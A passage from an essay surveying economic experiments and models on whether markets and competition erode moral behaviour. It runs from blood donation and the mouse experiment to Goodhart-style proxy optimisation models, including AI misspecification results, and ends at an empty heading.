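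Larger trials with real donations have mostly had the opposite result. Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer worked with the Swiss Red Cross and more than 10,000 previous donors in Zurich. A free lottery ticket raised the share who gave blood by about 5 percentage points, from 42%, while a free cholesterol test made no difference. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that rewards such as T-shirts and gift cards increased turnout by 15 to 20% at nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives in Ohio, though a good part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive. The same three economists reviewed the field evidence in 2013 and found that 18 of the 19 rewards they considered had raised donations. But a meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues, published the same year, found no clear effect.

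Titmuss was therefore wrong if he meant that any payment reduces the supply of blood. The trials are weaker evidence about wages for blood, because a regular donor can see a lottery ticket as a thank-you present rather than pay. They also do not refute most of Anderson's view, because donors who came for a gift card might value their donation differently from those who came unpaid, and a count of donations would not show the difference.

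### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) tested whether trading weakens people's concern for a third party. Participants in Bonn chose between receiving money and saving a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were not needed for other research, and laboratories would normally have killed them. Participants watched a video showing how mice were killed. The researchers carried out the participants' choices, so many of the mice went on to live for about two years.

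In the individual condition, each of 124 people could take €10 and let a mouse die, or take nothing and save it. In the bilateral market, 72 people bargained in pairs. The "seller" held a mouse, and if the seller and buyer agreed on how to split €20, they got the money and the mouse died. In a larger market, nine sellers and seven buyers bargained together. Both markets ran for ten rounds.

Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% let the mouse die for €10. In the markets, 72.2% of sellers in pairs and 75.9% of those in larger groups agreed to let it die for €10 or less. When Falk and Szech gave other people a list of rising payments to decide on alone, a similar share (71.9%) agreed only at €47.50. They also ran a market and a price list for gift coupons, where a sale harmed nobody, and trading made little difference to how much people valued the coupon. They concluded that markets erode moral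 values, perhaps because traders share the guilt, see others trading and concentrate on the bargaining.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew the opposite conclusion. They point out that nobody bargains in most markets. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and decides alone, like the people in the individual condition. If that condition represents the market, people in Bonn behaved better in the market than outside it.

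Breyer and Weimann also prefer to compare the number of mice killed. In the bilateral market, pairs reached a deal in 47.7% of cases, almost the same as the 45.9% of people who took the money when deciding alone. Falk and Szech partly answer this by arguing that deals should be rarer than individual decisions to take the money, because a deal needs two willing people. Using the values people revealed when deciding alone, they predicted deals in only 25.9% of cases. Breyer and Weimann show that a cruder version of this calculation is wrong, because one trader can accept less than €10 and leave more for the other. The 25.9% estimate uses the whole range of people's values, so it seems to avoid that mistake.

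Another of their objections is harder to answer. People in the markets made ten decisions, while people in the individual condition made one, and Falk and Szech recorded the lowest price that each seller accepted in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of accepting a low price in each round has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A group of such people would look much less moral after ten rounds than after one, even if nobody's values had changed.

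### Bargaining or repetition?

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. Participants in Zurich could take some money for themselves or have the researchers give a charity 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. When the researchers asked a separate group how most people would rate taking 20 francs and cancelling the donation, 61 of 62 expected disapproval.

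Some participants bargained in pairs over how to split 20 francs, knowing that a deal would cancel the donation. Others decided alone which splits with a passive partner they would accept. Half of each group did their task once and the other half did it ten times. The table gives the share of people who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less, based on the lowest sum each person accepted.

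| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the table's top-left and bottom-right cells, as Falk and Szech in effect did, reproduces their result almost exactly, but nearly all of the difference comes from the number of rounds. With about 100 people in each group, Bartling and colleagues could easily have missed a market effect of ten percentage points, though probably not one as large as the 26 points in the mouse experiment.

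Repeating the decision seems to have mattered because it gave people more chances to lapse. About 40% of those who decided alone ten times never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Among the rest, 89.5% accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission to be selfish in another. They claim only that economists know less than they had thought about whether markets erode morals, not that markets never do.

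Both experiments also bear less directly on Anderson and Sandel than the headlines implied. Falk and Szech put a price on the mouse in every condition, including the one without a market, so they compared market and non-market decisions about something that already had a price. To find out what pricing does, they would have needed a group who looked after mice without being offered money. As Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) pointed out, "erode" also suggests a lasting change in how people think, which an experiment of this kind can't establish.

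### Products that cost a stranger money

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up a laboratory market more like an ordinary shop's. Firms could make a cheap product that imposed a loss on a third person or a more expensive one that didn't, and consumers chose which to buy. Many Swiss participants kept buying and selling the harmless product, at a higher price, throughout the experiment. This mostly held even when the researchers added competing sellers or gave consumers less information. In China the harmful product was considerably more common, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market.

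In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for the third person than people who faced a comparable choice on their own. Buyers who care about strangers therefore still care when they shop, but some of them seem to act on it less. Brennan and Jaworski could welcome the fact that buyers still care, since it means that people can express a moral concern by paying for it. A critic could reply that the concern had become one more product feature, which people buy when the extra cost is low enough.

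None of these experiments lasted more than a few months, and people may need generations to learn the morals of a market society. In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke looked for such long-run effects in the folk tales of 943 pre-industrial societies. Societies that traded with other communities and used money had more stories about helping, trust, guilt and shame, and about moral rules that apply to everyone, not just to one's own group. Societies close to old trade routes, or in places where varied natural conditions gave neighbours different goods to exchange, showed the same pattern. Enke takes this as tentative evidence that markets partly caused the differences in morality.

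Folk tales are an indirect measure of how people behaved, and trade between villages is very different from shopping in a modern supermarket. Still, the study counts against the broad claim that markets make people less moral. It doesn't contradict Anderson, because a society could teach its members to deal honestly with strangers and also encourage them to put a price on things they should love or respect.

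### Morrie and the profitable firm

Barry Maguire, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues in *Efficient Markets and Alienation* (2021) that people who behave as the theory of efficient markets requires can't show care for one another through their work. He thinks this claim needs no experiment. He makes his example as favourable to the market as he can, with a manager who obeys the law, doesn't mislead customers or fix prices, and lives in a society that looks after the unemployed. She pursues profit only because she believes that everyone benefits when firms do so.

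Caring about people, for Maguire, requires being moved by their needs for their own sake. He argues that the manager isn't, in two steps.

1. Her commitment to profit excludes other motives. Morrie, a loyal elderly employee, needs one more month of work to qualify for his pension. The manager may be sorry for him and help him in her own time, but she won't keep him on if it costs the firm money, just as a good teacher won't raise a mark because a student needs it.
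2. Her commitment to profit isn't itself a form of care. Profit has no value of its own, and is at least two stages away from anyone's welfare: it promotes efficiency, which may promote the general good. If she gives her staff a bonus because happy people work harder, their happiness matters to her as a means to output.

One reply to Maguire is that a manager who cares about her staff may make more profit than a ruthless one. Maguire agrees that this can happen, but argues that she would still have to stop acting on her concern whenever it became unprofitable. He compares her to a young philosopher who becomes fond of a senior professor but is ready to drop him once he can no longer help her career. Another reply is that people can care for one another at home and leave work to the market. Maguire answers that a pastry chef can show love in the details of a cake, so people lose something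 if they keep care out of their work.

He calls this loss an opportunity cost and doesn't conclude that anyone should abolish markets, since nobody yet knows what would work better. His argument applies only to managers committed solely to profit. A baker who keeps an old employee out of loyalty and earns a little less isn't alienated in his sense, but she can't claim that the theory of efficient markets justifies what she does.

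Here, replacing judgement with prices is part of the theory. Its defenders say that prices already reflect everyone's interests, so a manager who considers Morrie's needs separately would be counting them twice. This defence is weaker because prices don't reflect everyone's interests equally. They give more weight to the wants of people with more money, and Morrie has little.

### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes exactly how a number can replace a person's own judgement. It happens when three things are true.

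1. Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working out what they are. A student wants a good legal education but doesn't yet know what that would mean for her.
2. Her surroundings present an explicit and usually simpler version of those values, often as a number. An American magazine, *US News & World Report*, ranks law schools.
3. She takes over this version as it stands, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of life. She aims for the highest-ranked school that will admit her.

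Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder studied how law school rankings affected students' choices. Before the rankings appeared, students compared schools that had different missions, such as corporate law, academic research or serving a poor community, and this led many to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most let the rankings decide. Some did so for a practical reason, since employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the ranking itself.

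Rewards can't fully explain why people let a number replace a fuller judgement. Nguyen gives the example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report in which they called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rank higher, although no money or power depended on their rank.

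Nguyen thinks such numbers are attractive for several reasons. People tend to believe what they can take in easily, and numbers are familiar. A ranking is also easy to explain to parents and colleagues, whereas a student may struggle to say why a lower-ranked school felt right. And a clear score brings relief, as in a game, because people know what to aim for and how well they are doing. *Objectivity Laundering*, a Porchlight Books essay connected with Nguyen's later book *The Score*, adds that people can hide from a hard decision behind a metric that looks objective, and for that reason it calls value capture "the new bad faith".

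Nguyen argues that a better metric wouldn't solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply without local knowledge. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge its size. Acres are much easier for a distant official to use, but ten acres may or may not support a family. People who adopt an institution's measure as a value are therefore adopting something designed for distant officials.

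Nguyen thinks captured values are harmful because they fit people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully. Someone who keeps to the official scale never makes this kind of adjustment. Nguyen doesn't conclude that people should avoid metrics. A walker who counts her steps is still using her own judgement if she asks every few months whether she feels any better for it.

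Prices fit this account less well than rankings do. A shopper normally weighs a price against her own reasons for wanting something, and she doesn't try to pay as much as she can. Hayek's paper mill can sell to a church and to a society of atheists without changing what either cares about. Money is more like a score for the people who earn it. A publisher might sincerely say that she cares about good books, yet judge last year's list by its sales and choose next year's on the same basis. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the publisher still describes her values as she always did but now uses sales to decide what satisfies them. This plausibly describes much of commercial life, but his detailed evidence comes from rankings and official statistics, so it supports the claim about prices only indirectly.

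The publisher could avoid capture by sometimes asking whether she is glad she published her bestsellers, but she may not be able to act on the answer. Law schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and then lost applicants and donations, so their administrators had to pursue a higher ranking even if their own values hadn't changed.

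## Does competition pull profit apart from benefit to customers?

A firm's owner can be as tied to profit as a law school's administrators are to its ranking. A cereal maker may care a great deal about whether her cereal is good for children, but she can't stay open if she loses money, and her rivals' actions affect how easily she can avoid losses.

### Drivers leaving Chicago

Most economic models assume that firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices, as Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection*. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) thought that economists could do without this assumption. He supposed instead that managers know little about the future and may even choose blindly. Firms that happen to cover their costs stay in business, and the others disappear. The survivors eventually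 look as though somebody had planned them for profit, whatever their managers intended.

The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) retells his best-known illustration. Many people drive out of Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the cars will be several hours later, even though no driver chose a road for its petrol. If the stations were on another road, the drivers who got far would be on that one.

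Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability". A firm can therefore survive without earning as much as it could. An owner with a comfortable margin can spend some of it on better grain, or on keeping an elderly employee until his pension starts. Competition restricts what owners can do mainly by shrinking their margins, because an owner who barely breaks even can't afford such spending.

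Another American economist, Sidney Winter, objected that this kind of selection works only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful and other firms can copy it. A firm that made money by luck may do something different next year. Where competition is weak, badly run firms can last for decades.

Selection for profit often favours customers. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Merciful Maximization of the Market* that a profit-maximising firm has to pay attention to costs, customers and risks all at once, even when doing so makes it unpopular. Travel agencies went bankrupt when people began booking trips online, and Caplan thinks society was better off because the agencies had stopped being useful. He thinks progress would stop if every firm had to ask whether cutting costs would hurt anyone pitiable.

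Caplan treats maximising profit as getting the most value for consumers out of each dollar of cost. This is right if customers pay more only for things that are better for them, and if the firm bears all its costs. The first condition fails when a cartoon tiger on a cereal box gets customers to pay more without making the cereal better for them. Competition would favour the tiger just as it favours an online booking site, because both raise profit.

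### A bonus for filling boxes

Firms have limited money and attention, so work that raises profit can displace work that doesn't. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991 for an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a worker at a cereal factory fills boxes, which her employer counts, and inspects grain, which he has no way of checking. She puts *x* units of effort into filling and *y* into inspection. Her pride in her work makes each unit of effort worth 6 to her, and the employer adds a bonus of *b* for each unit she puts into filling. Effort is tiring, and doing more of one task makes the other more tiring too:

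payoff = 6x + 6y + bx − (½x² + ½y² + ½xy)

She adds effort to each task until the next unit would tire her as much as it rewards her. This gives two equations, x + ½y = 6 + b and y + ½x = 6, with the following solutions.

| Bonus | Filling | Inspection | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The bonus makes her work harder, but at 6 she no longer inspects any grain because she has no energy left for it. This isn't crowding out, since she takes as much pride in inspection as she ever did.

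Each extra unit of bonus adds 4/3 units of filling and removes 2/3 of a unit of inspection, so it raises the value of her work only if a unit of inspection is worth less than twice as much as a unit of filling. If inspection is worth three times as much as filling, the value of her work falls from 16 to 14 and then to 12 as the bonus rises, and the employer should pay no bonus at all. If the two tasks didn't compete for her energy (if the term ½xy were missing), a bonus for filling would leave inspection unchanged.

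The same arithmetic can describe the whole company. Filling stands for whatever shoppers notice, such as sweetness, and inspection for what they don't, such as traces of pesticide. The bonus is the extra profit from a noticeable improvement. When more companies compete for the same shoppers, a small noticeable improvement can win many more of them, so the bonus grows. An employer who sees the grain getting worse can lower the bonus, but nobody sets it in a market, although a government can change it with a tax or a labelling rule.

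### Braganza's model of competition by proxy

Oliver Braganza, a researcher at the University of Bonn, thinks this difference makes Goodhart's law more dangerous for whole markets than for single firms. A firm that rewards the wrong thing may go bankrupt, but nothing similar removes a market that does. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates such a system. In the simulation, people choose how hard to work, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, and practices survive or disappear, as in Alchian's argument.

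In most of the simulations, 100 people share a goal but compete on a proxy for it. They could be scientists who compete on publications, or firms that compete on profit. Each person has a practice, meaning a way of working, which the model represents as an angle θ. At 0° the practice serves only the proxy. A second angle, γ, separates the proxy from the goal. Someone who puts in effort *e* produces:

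proxy = e × cos θ

goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

The quality of the proxy is cos γ, which is how much a unit of effort aimed entirely at the proxy advances the goal. If γ is 0°, the proxy and the goal are the same. At 45°, pursuing the proxy achieves 71% as much of the goal as pursuing the goal directly, and at 90° it achieves none of it. Beyond 90° it does harm, as when a factory increases its profit by dumping waste.

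In the main version, people choose only their effort. They want to stay above a survival threshold on the proxy, and falling short matters more than twice as much to them as exceeding it by the same amount. They may also care about the goal itself. They weigh these concerns against the burden of effort, which is lower for talented people.

In each round, people below the threshold risk losing their place. A newcomer who replaces one of them copies a randomly chosen winner's practice, with a small random change, but does not inherit the winner's talent. Practices that produce a lot of the proxy therefore spread, even if nobody adopts them for that reason. Braganza measures competition by the share of people below the threshold.

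When nobody cared about the goal for its own sake, practices drifted towards the proxy, and did so faster when competition was more intense. Over 100 rounds, results were best when about 60% of people were below the threshold. With less competition people didn't work as hard, and with more of it many fell so far behind that they gave up. When γ was 90°, proxy performance was still best at about 60%, but performance on the goal was best with much less competition, so anyone who judged the system by its proxy would have recommended too much competition.

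Braganza then ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds with people who cared moderately about the goal. Practices stopped drifting before they served only the proxy. They stopped at about the same angle at every level of competition, and competition affected only how quickly they got there.

A simplified model without the threshold shows why the drift stops. Suppose a unit of the proxy and a unit of the goal are each worth 1 to everyone, γ is 45°, and an effort of e lowers a person's payoff by e²/20. People then choose an effort of 10 × [cos θ + cos(45° − θ)].

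| Practice | Effort | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (only the proxy) | 17.1 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 11.25° | 18.1 | 17.8 | 15.1 |
| 22.5° | 18.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 45° (only the goal) | 17.1 | 12.1 | 17.1 |

People at 0° gain the most on the proxy per unit of effort, but they make less progress on the goal they care about, so they work less hard than people at 11.25° and lose to them. Winners therefore gather around 11.25°. If nobody cared about the goal, effort would be 10 × cos θ, and people at 0° would win.

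Braganza also tried letting people choose both their practice and their effort. In the simplified version, they would choose 22.5°, where their total reward is highest. In his simulations, the angle at which practices settled roughly doubled. This suggests that a baker who cares about her customers may serve them better if she decides how to bake her own bread than if she has to copy the most profitable bakery.

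He calls the result lock-in. Everybody values the goal and knows they could do more for it, but the system stays as it is because those who do more lose to those who don't.

Nobody has measured γ for a real market, but Braganza suspects that it is often closer to 90° than to 0° in complex societies, because complexity creates more ways to game a measure. His model has no customers who could notice a bad product and stop buying it. In the model, the drift stops only because the people doing the work care about the goal. If a firm's owners and managers care only about their returns, the model predicts that its practices will end up serving profit alone.

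The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known popular statement of this worry in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", named after a god who demanded child sacrifice. He argued that whenever people compete for one thing, somebody can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The others must then sacrifice it too or lose, and eventually everybody has given it up and nobody is ahead. Alexander also listed forces that slow this process, including spare resources, agreements between competitors, and customers who want good products. His essay is a collection of examples, so it can't show how often these forces outweigh the pressure to make such sacrifices.

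### Can an owner afford to be good?

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer explains how competition can spread conduct that most of the competitors dislike. He assumes that owners value behaving ethically and spend more on it when they are richer, as they do on holidays.

Suppose a shoemaker sells 10,000 pairs a year at $12. A pair costs $10 to make with adult workers and would cost $9 with children. She earns $20,000 a year if she refuses to hire children, and would earn $30,000 if she hired them. Then her rivals hire children, and the price falls to $10.20. Now she earns $2,000 if she still refuses and $12,000 if she doesn't. Refusing costs her $10,000 a year at either price, but that has risen from a third of what she could earn to five-sixths. If the price falls below $10, she has to hire children or close, even if she isn't greedy.

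Competition pushes firms to copy bad conduct only when that conduct saves or earns money. A bribe that reduces a firm's taxes lowers its costs, which puts pressure on its competitors to bribe too. A bribe for a permit the firm was entitled to raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain to the police. Shleifer notes that such bribes are still common. In some countries officials have to buy their jobs, and only those who will collect bribes can afford them.

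Shleifer doubts the usual remedies can do much about this. Shoppers may disapprove of child labour, but in the short run most want cheaper shoes. Campaigners can shame Nike into changing because its brand earns it extra profit, but a subcontractor with no profit to spare can't afford to change. Governments often fail to enforce their own rules.

Yet he expects competition to improve behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. He also warns that banning a practice such as child labour can do harm, since some children who don't work go hungry. His paper is a short argument from five cases, and it doesn't test the long-run claim.

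### Syrup and a price cut

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Morality of Markets* (2023). They prove that under certain conditions the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically firms behave, even when customers prefer the less ethical product.

Suppose shoppers like syrup in their cereal and value a box without it at 30 cents less. A maker thinks the syrup is bad for children, and leaving it out is worth 40 cents a box to her. If she leaves it out and cuts the price by 30 cents, shoppers find the box as attractive as before, so she keeps her customers. She gives up 30 cents a box for something worth 40 cents to her, however many rivals she has. A maker who values leaving out the syrup at only 20 cents a box will keep it in, even if she has no rivals.

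The price cut is essential. Suppose a regulator fixes the price, and the maker earns $1 on every box and has 1,000 customers. If she leaves out the syrup, some of them switch to other cereals. Leaving out the syrup is worth 40 cents a box to her, and the figures below add this to her profit.

| | Keeps the syrup | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed, few rivals (100 customers leave) | $1,000 | $1,260 |
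| Price fixed, many rivals (600 customers leave) | $1,000 | $560 |
| Price cut by 30 cents (nobody leaves) | $1,000 | $1,100 |

When the price is fixed, competition does erode her ethics, because she can only keep her customers by changing the recipe. If shoppers disliked syrup, the same competition would improve the cereal. Dewatripont and Tirole mention taxis, notaries and, in some health systems, doctors as suppliers who can't set their own prices.

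Competition can also put pressure on the most ethical firms when firms set their own prices. If the maker earned only 20 cents a box, she couldn't cut the price by 30 cents without making a loss. Dewatripont and Tirole show that very ethical firms and non-profit organisations may then have to behave more like their less ethical rivals. The two economists would rather protect such suppliers, in health care for example, than weaken competition everywhere.

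Their result requires that a supplier cares about consequences in proportion to how much she sells. A supplier who follows a rule however much she sells, such as never selling syrup to children, may become more or less willing to keep it as competition changes. The proof also leaves out Shleifer's main assumption, since it treats an ethical gain as worth the same to a supplier whether she is poor or rich. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether owners' scruples weaken as their incomes fall, and on how close the owners already are to making a loss.

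Firms may behave badly even where competition makes no difference. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, if no maker cares about children's health, every maker adds syrup to its product, however many firms compete.

### OxyContin

Dewatripont and Tirole count doctors who overprescribe opioids among the suppliers who can tell themselves that somebody else would do it anyway. OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, is an example of many separate businesses doing the same harm. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* recounts how its maker, Purdue Pharma, won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1990s and then marketed the drug aggressively, playing down the risk of addiction. Purdue kept promoting OxyContin while evidence of addiction grew.

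Purdue couldn't have sold so much without help. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, and pharmacies kept filling them for patients who came back for years. Consultants at McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for every customer who overdosed on pills they sold. The official who led the drug's approval later took a job at Purdue. These people didn't need to conspire, because each could gain separately from selling something people would pay for. A doctor who refused a patient a prescription could lose that patient to a less careful colleague.

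Over the next two decades, hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses. Many of these deaths involved heroin or fentanyl, so the total doesn't measure how many people OxyContin killed. Purdue and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes.

A reader of the essay objected that the market had efficiently supplied what people wanted, and that the problem was their wanting something bad for them. This describes patients who were already addicted well. It fits new patients less well, because they relied on doctors whom Purdue's salespeople had misled about the risk. Many patients and doctors would have refused the drug if they had known how addictive it was. Purdue's profits grew partly because it changed people's beliefs, which an ordinary theory of supply and demand takes as given.

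The case also involved crime, so it doesn't show how competition affects firms that obey the law. But the drug passed through several businesses, each with its own professional standards, and none of them stopped it.

### Forty-five experiments and one survey

A single scandal can't show whether competition usually makes people behave worse, and experiments have given conflicting answers, as in the dispute over Falk and Szech's mouse experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, studied how much the answer depends on the experiment's design. They invited research teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, ran 45 of the designs at the same time, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. Each design had a competitive and a non-competitive version.

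The teams designed very different tests. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie. They earned 10 pence per puzzle, and in the competitive version they got another 70 pence if they reported more than another participant. In another, the person who did best at a tedious task in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Lying helped people win the puzzle contest, but the charity decision couldn't affect who won the other contest because it came afterwards.

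On average, competition made moral behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.144, so there is probably a small effect.

Results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran one of these designs could expect a result anywhere from a harm of 0.48 to an improvement of 0.31. A confident claim in either direction therefore deserves little trust if it rests on a single experiment.

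These participants were strangers competing online for small sums. None of them could go bankrupt, and practices did not spread through copying the winners over many rounds, as they do in Braganza's model. The study is good evidence that taking part in a contest does little to most people's morals, but much weaker evidence about which firms survive twenty years of competition.

In a survey published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 American financial executives about the earnings their companies report each quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that meant giving up some value. And 78% would sacrifice some value to make earnings look smoother, though most of them only a little.

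These executives used reported earnings as a target because investors use them to judge future profit. Shleifer explains that competition makes them do it, because a company with a high share price can buy other companies with its shares and attract good staff with share options, while a company with a low share price may be bought by a rival. An executive who refuses to cut maintenance might lose the company to someone willing to cut it. Customers can suffer too, if the missing maintenance makes a product worse. But the executives were describing what they would do, so the survey doesn't show how much value they destroyed.

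### What keeps profit close to benefit

Many products are good even though their makers want to make money, partly because customers come back. Suppose a baker can save 40 cents by making a loaf with stale flour. She earns 10 cents on a loaf made with fresh flour, and a satisfied customer will buy 50 more. If she cheats and the customer doesn't come back, she gains 40 cents and loses $5 in future profit. A roofer has much less to lose, because a customer may not need another roof for thirty years.

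Competition can weaken this restraint as well as strengthen it. If rivals push the baker's profit down to half a cent a loaf, losing the customer costs her only 25 cents, and cheating pays. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that firms will protect their reputations only if honest trading earns them more than they could make by cheating and leaving. Customers need enough competition to be able to switch sellers, but not so much that an honest firm loses little profit when they do.

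Reputation gives the roofer the same incentive as the baker, because the roofer's customers can warn their neighbours about a leak. Reputation works badly when customers can't judge quality even after buying. A driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether the car needed the new part. Reviews also come too late when harms take decades to appear. People who eat sugary cereal as children can rarely tell later which brand damaged their health.

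A new firm can win over customers whom existing firms treat badly, as online booking sites did with travel agencies' customers. But if customers can't see that its product is better, they won't pay more for it, and the firm has to lower quality as its rivals do. Patents and high start-up costs also keep new firms out. And a new firm can't help students who want a campus without TikTok. Where a product is addictive, new firms may do harm, because more sellers then compete to supply it.

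Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, including harm to people who never bought anything from the firm. It works best when one identifiable firm causes a sudden injury, such as from an exploding boiler. It is weak when harm is slow or has many causes, and when the damage is greater than everything the firm owns. Purdue went bankrupt, and in 2025, almost thirty years after OxyContin went on sale, the company and its owners, the Sackler family, agreed to pay about $7 billion.

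Owners can also decide to give up some profit. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they legally can and let shareholders spend it on good causes if they wish. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. If a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river and a clean-up costs $5 million, shareholders who care about the river would rather the factory kept it clean. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on what they value and then pursue it, even if it isn't the highest share price.

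This restraint doesn't work if the owners don't care, and it can fail even if they do. Suppose the company with the clean factory has a million shares, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers 90 cents a share above their current value. Someone with 100 shares gains $90 by selling, and her shares will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. She may sell even though she would have voted to give up the $90 to protect the river. If most shareholders reason as she does, the bidder gets the factory. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

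## When does optimising a proxy make things worse?

A cereal maker that pursues only profit may still leave children better fed, if more profitable recipes are mostly better for them too. Every measure is imperfect, so critics of the profit motive can't just show that profit is an imperfect measure of the good. Computer scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when pursuing a proxy does harm. Most had AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to anything that searches for higher values of a measure, including a firm or an industry.

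According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimising a proxy harder can make true value rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A constant error makes no difference, because if every cereal's score is ten points too high, the ranking is still correct. Other errors only slow progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that a system that learns by trial and error can stall near a poor option with a middling score, even though the best option scores higher. A dull cereal that sells fairly well might delay the search for a better one in the same way.

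### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of features people care about. People always want more of each feature, but resources are limited, so eventually more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a lower bound. A designer who can't write down everything that matters gives a machine a proxy that rewards only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

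They prove that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound.

1. Suppose the machine has settled while some missing feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the machine would not have settled there.

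The machine doesn't need to be hostile to the missing features. It runs them down because they use resources.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the site may pass through 5 units of each of the four, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But it then continues past that point and, if none of the four can fall below zero, ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, a total of about 14.

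### Neth's example

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reduces the model to two features, happiness and beauty. The same numbers can describe a cereal with a quality that shoppers can see, *x*, and one that they can't, *y*. Its value is *x* + *y*, neither quality can fall below zero, and the maker's resources impose a limit:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a quality therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The best cereal has about 3.32 units of each quality and a value of 6.64. The table shows what can happen if a maker starts with 3 units of each and cares only about visible quality.

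| Visible quality | Hidden quality | Resources used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first, the maker can use spare resources to raise visible quality without lowering hidden quality. Once those run out, any further gain in visible quality means giving up hidden quality, and each unit given up adds less visible quality than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08 units of visible quality.

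If the maker starts with 2 units of each, the value is 4. Pursuing visible quality still leads to the cereal with a value of 4.25, but this time customers end up slightly better off. Whether pursuing the proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point.

Neth separates two kinds of loss. Compared with the best possible cereal, the loss is 2.40 from either starting point. Compared with the original cereal, there is a loss of 1.75 from the better start and a gain of 0.25 from the worse one. The 2.40 is how much it would be worth paying to find out the true value and pursue that instead. A laboratory that could reveal hidden quality might therefore be well worth its cost even in a market that is already improving.

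### Compactness and balance

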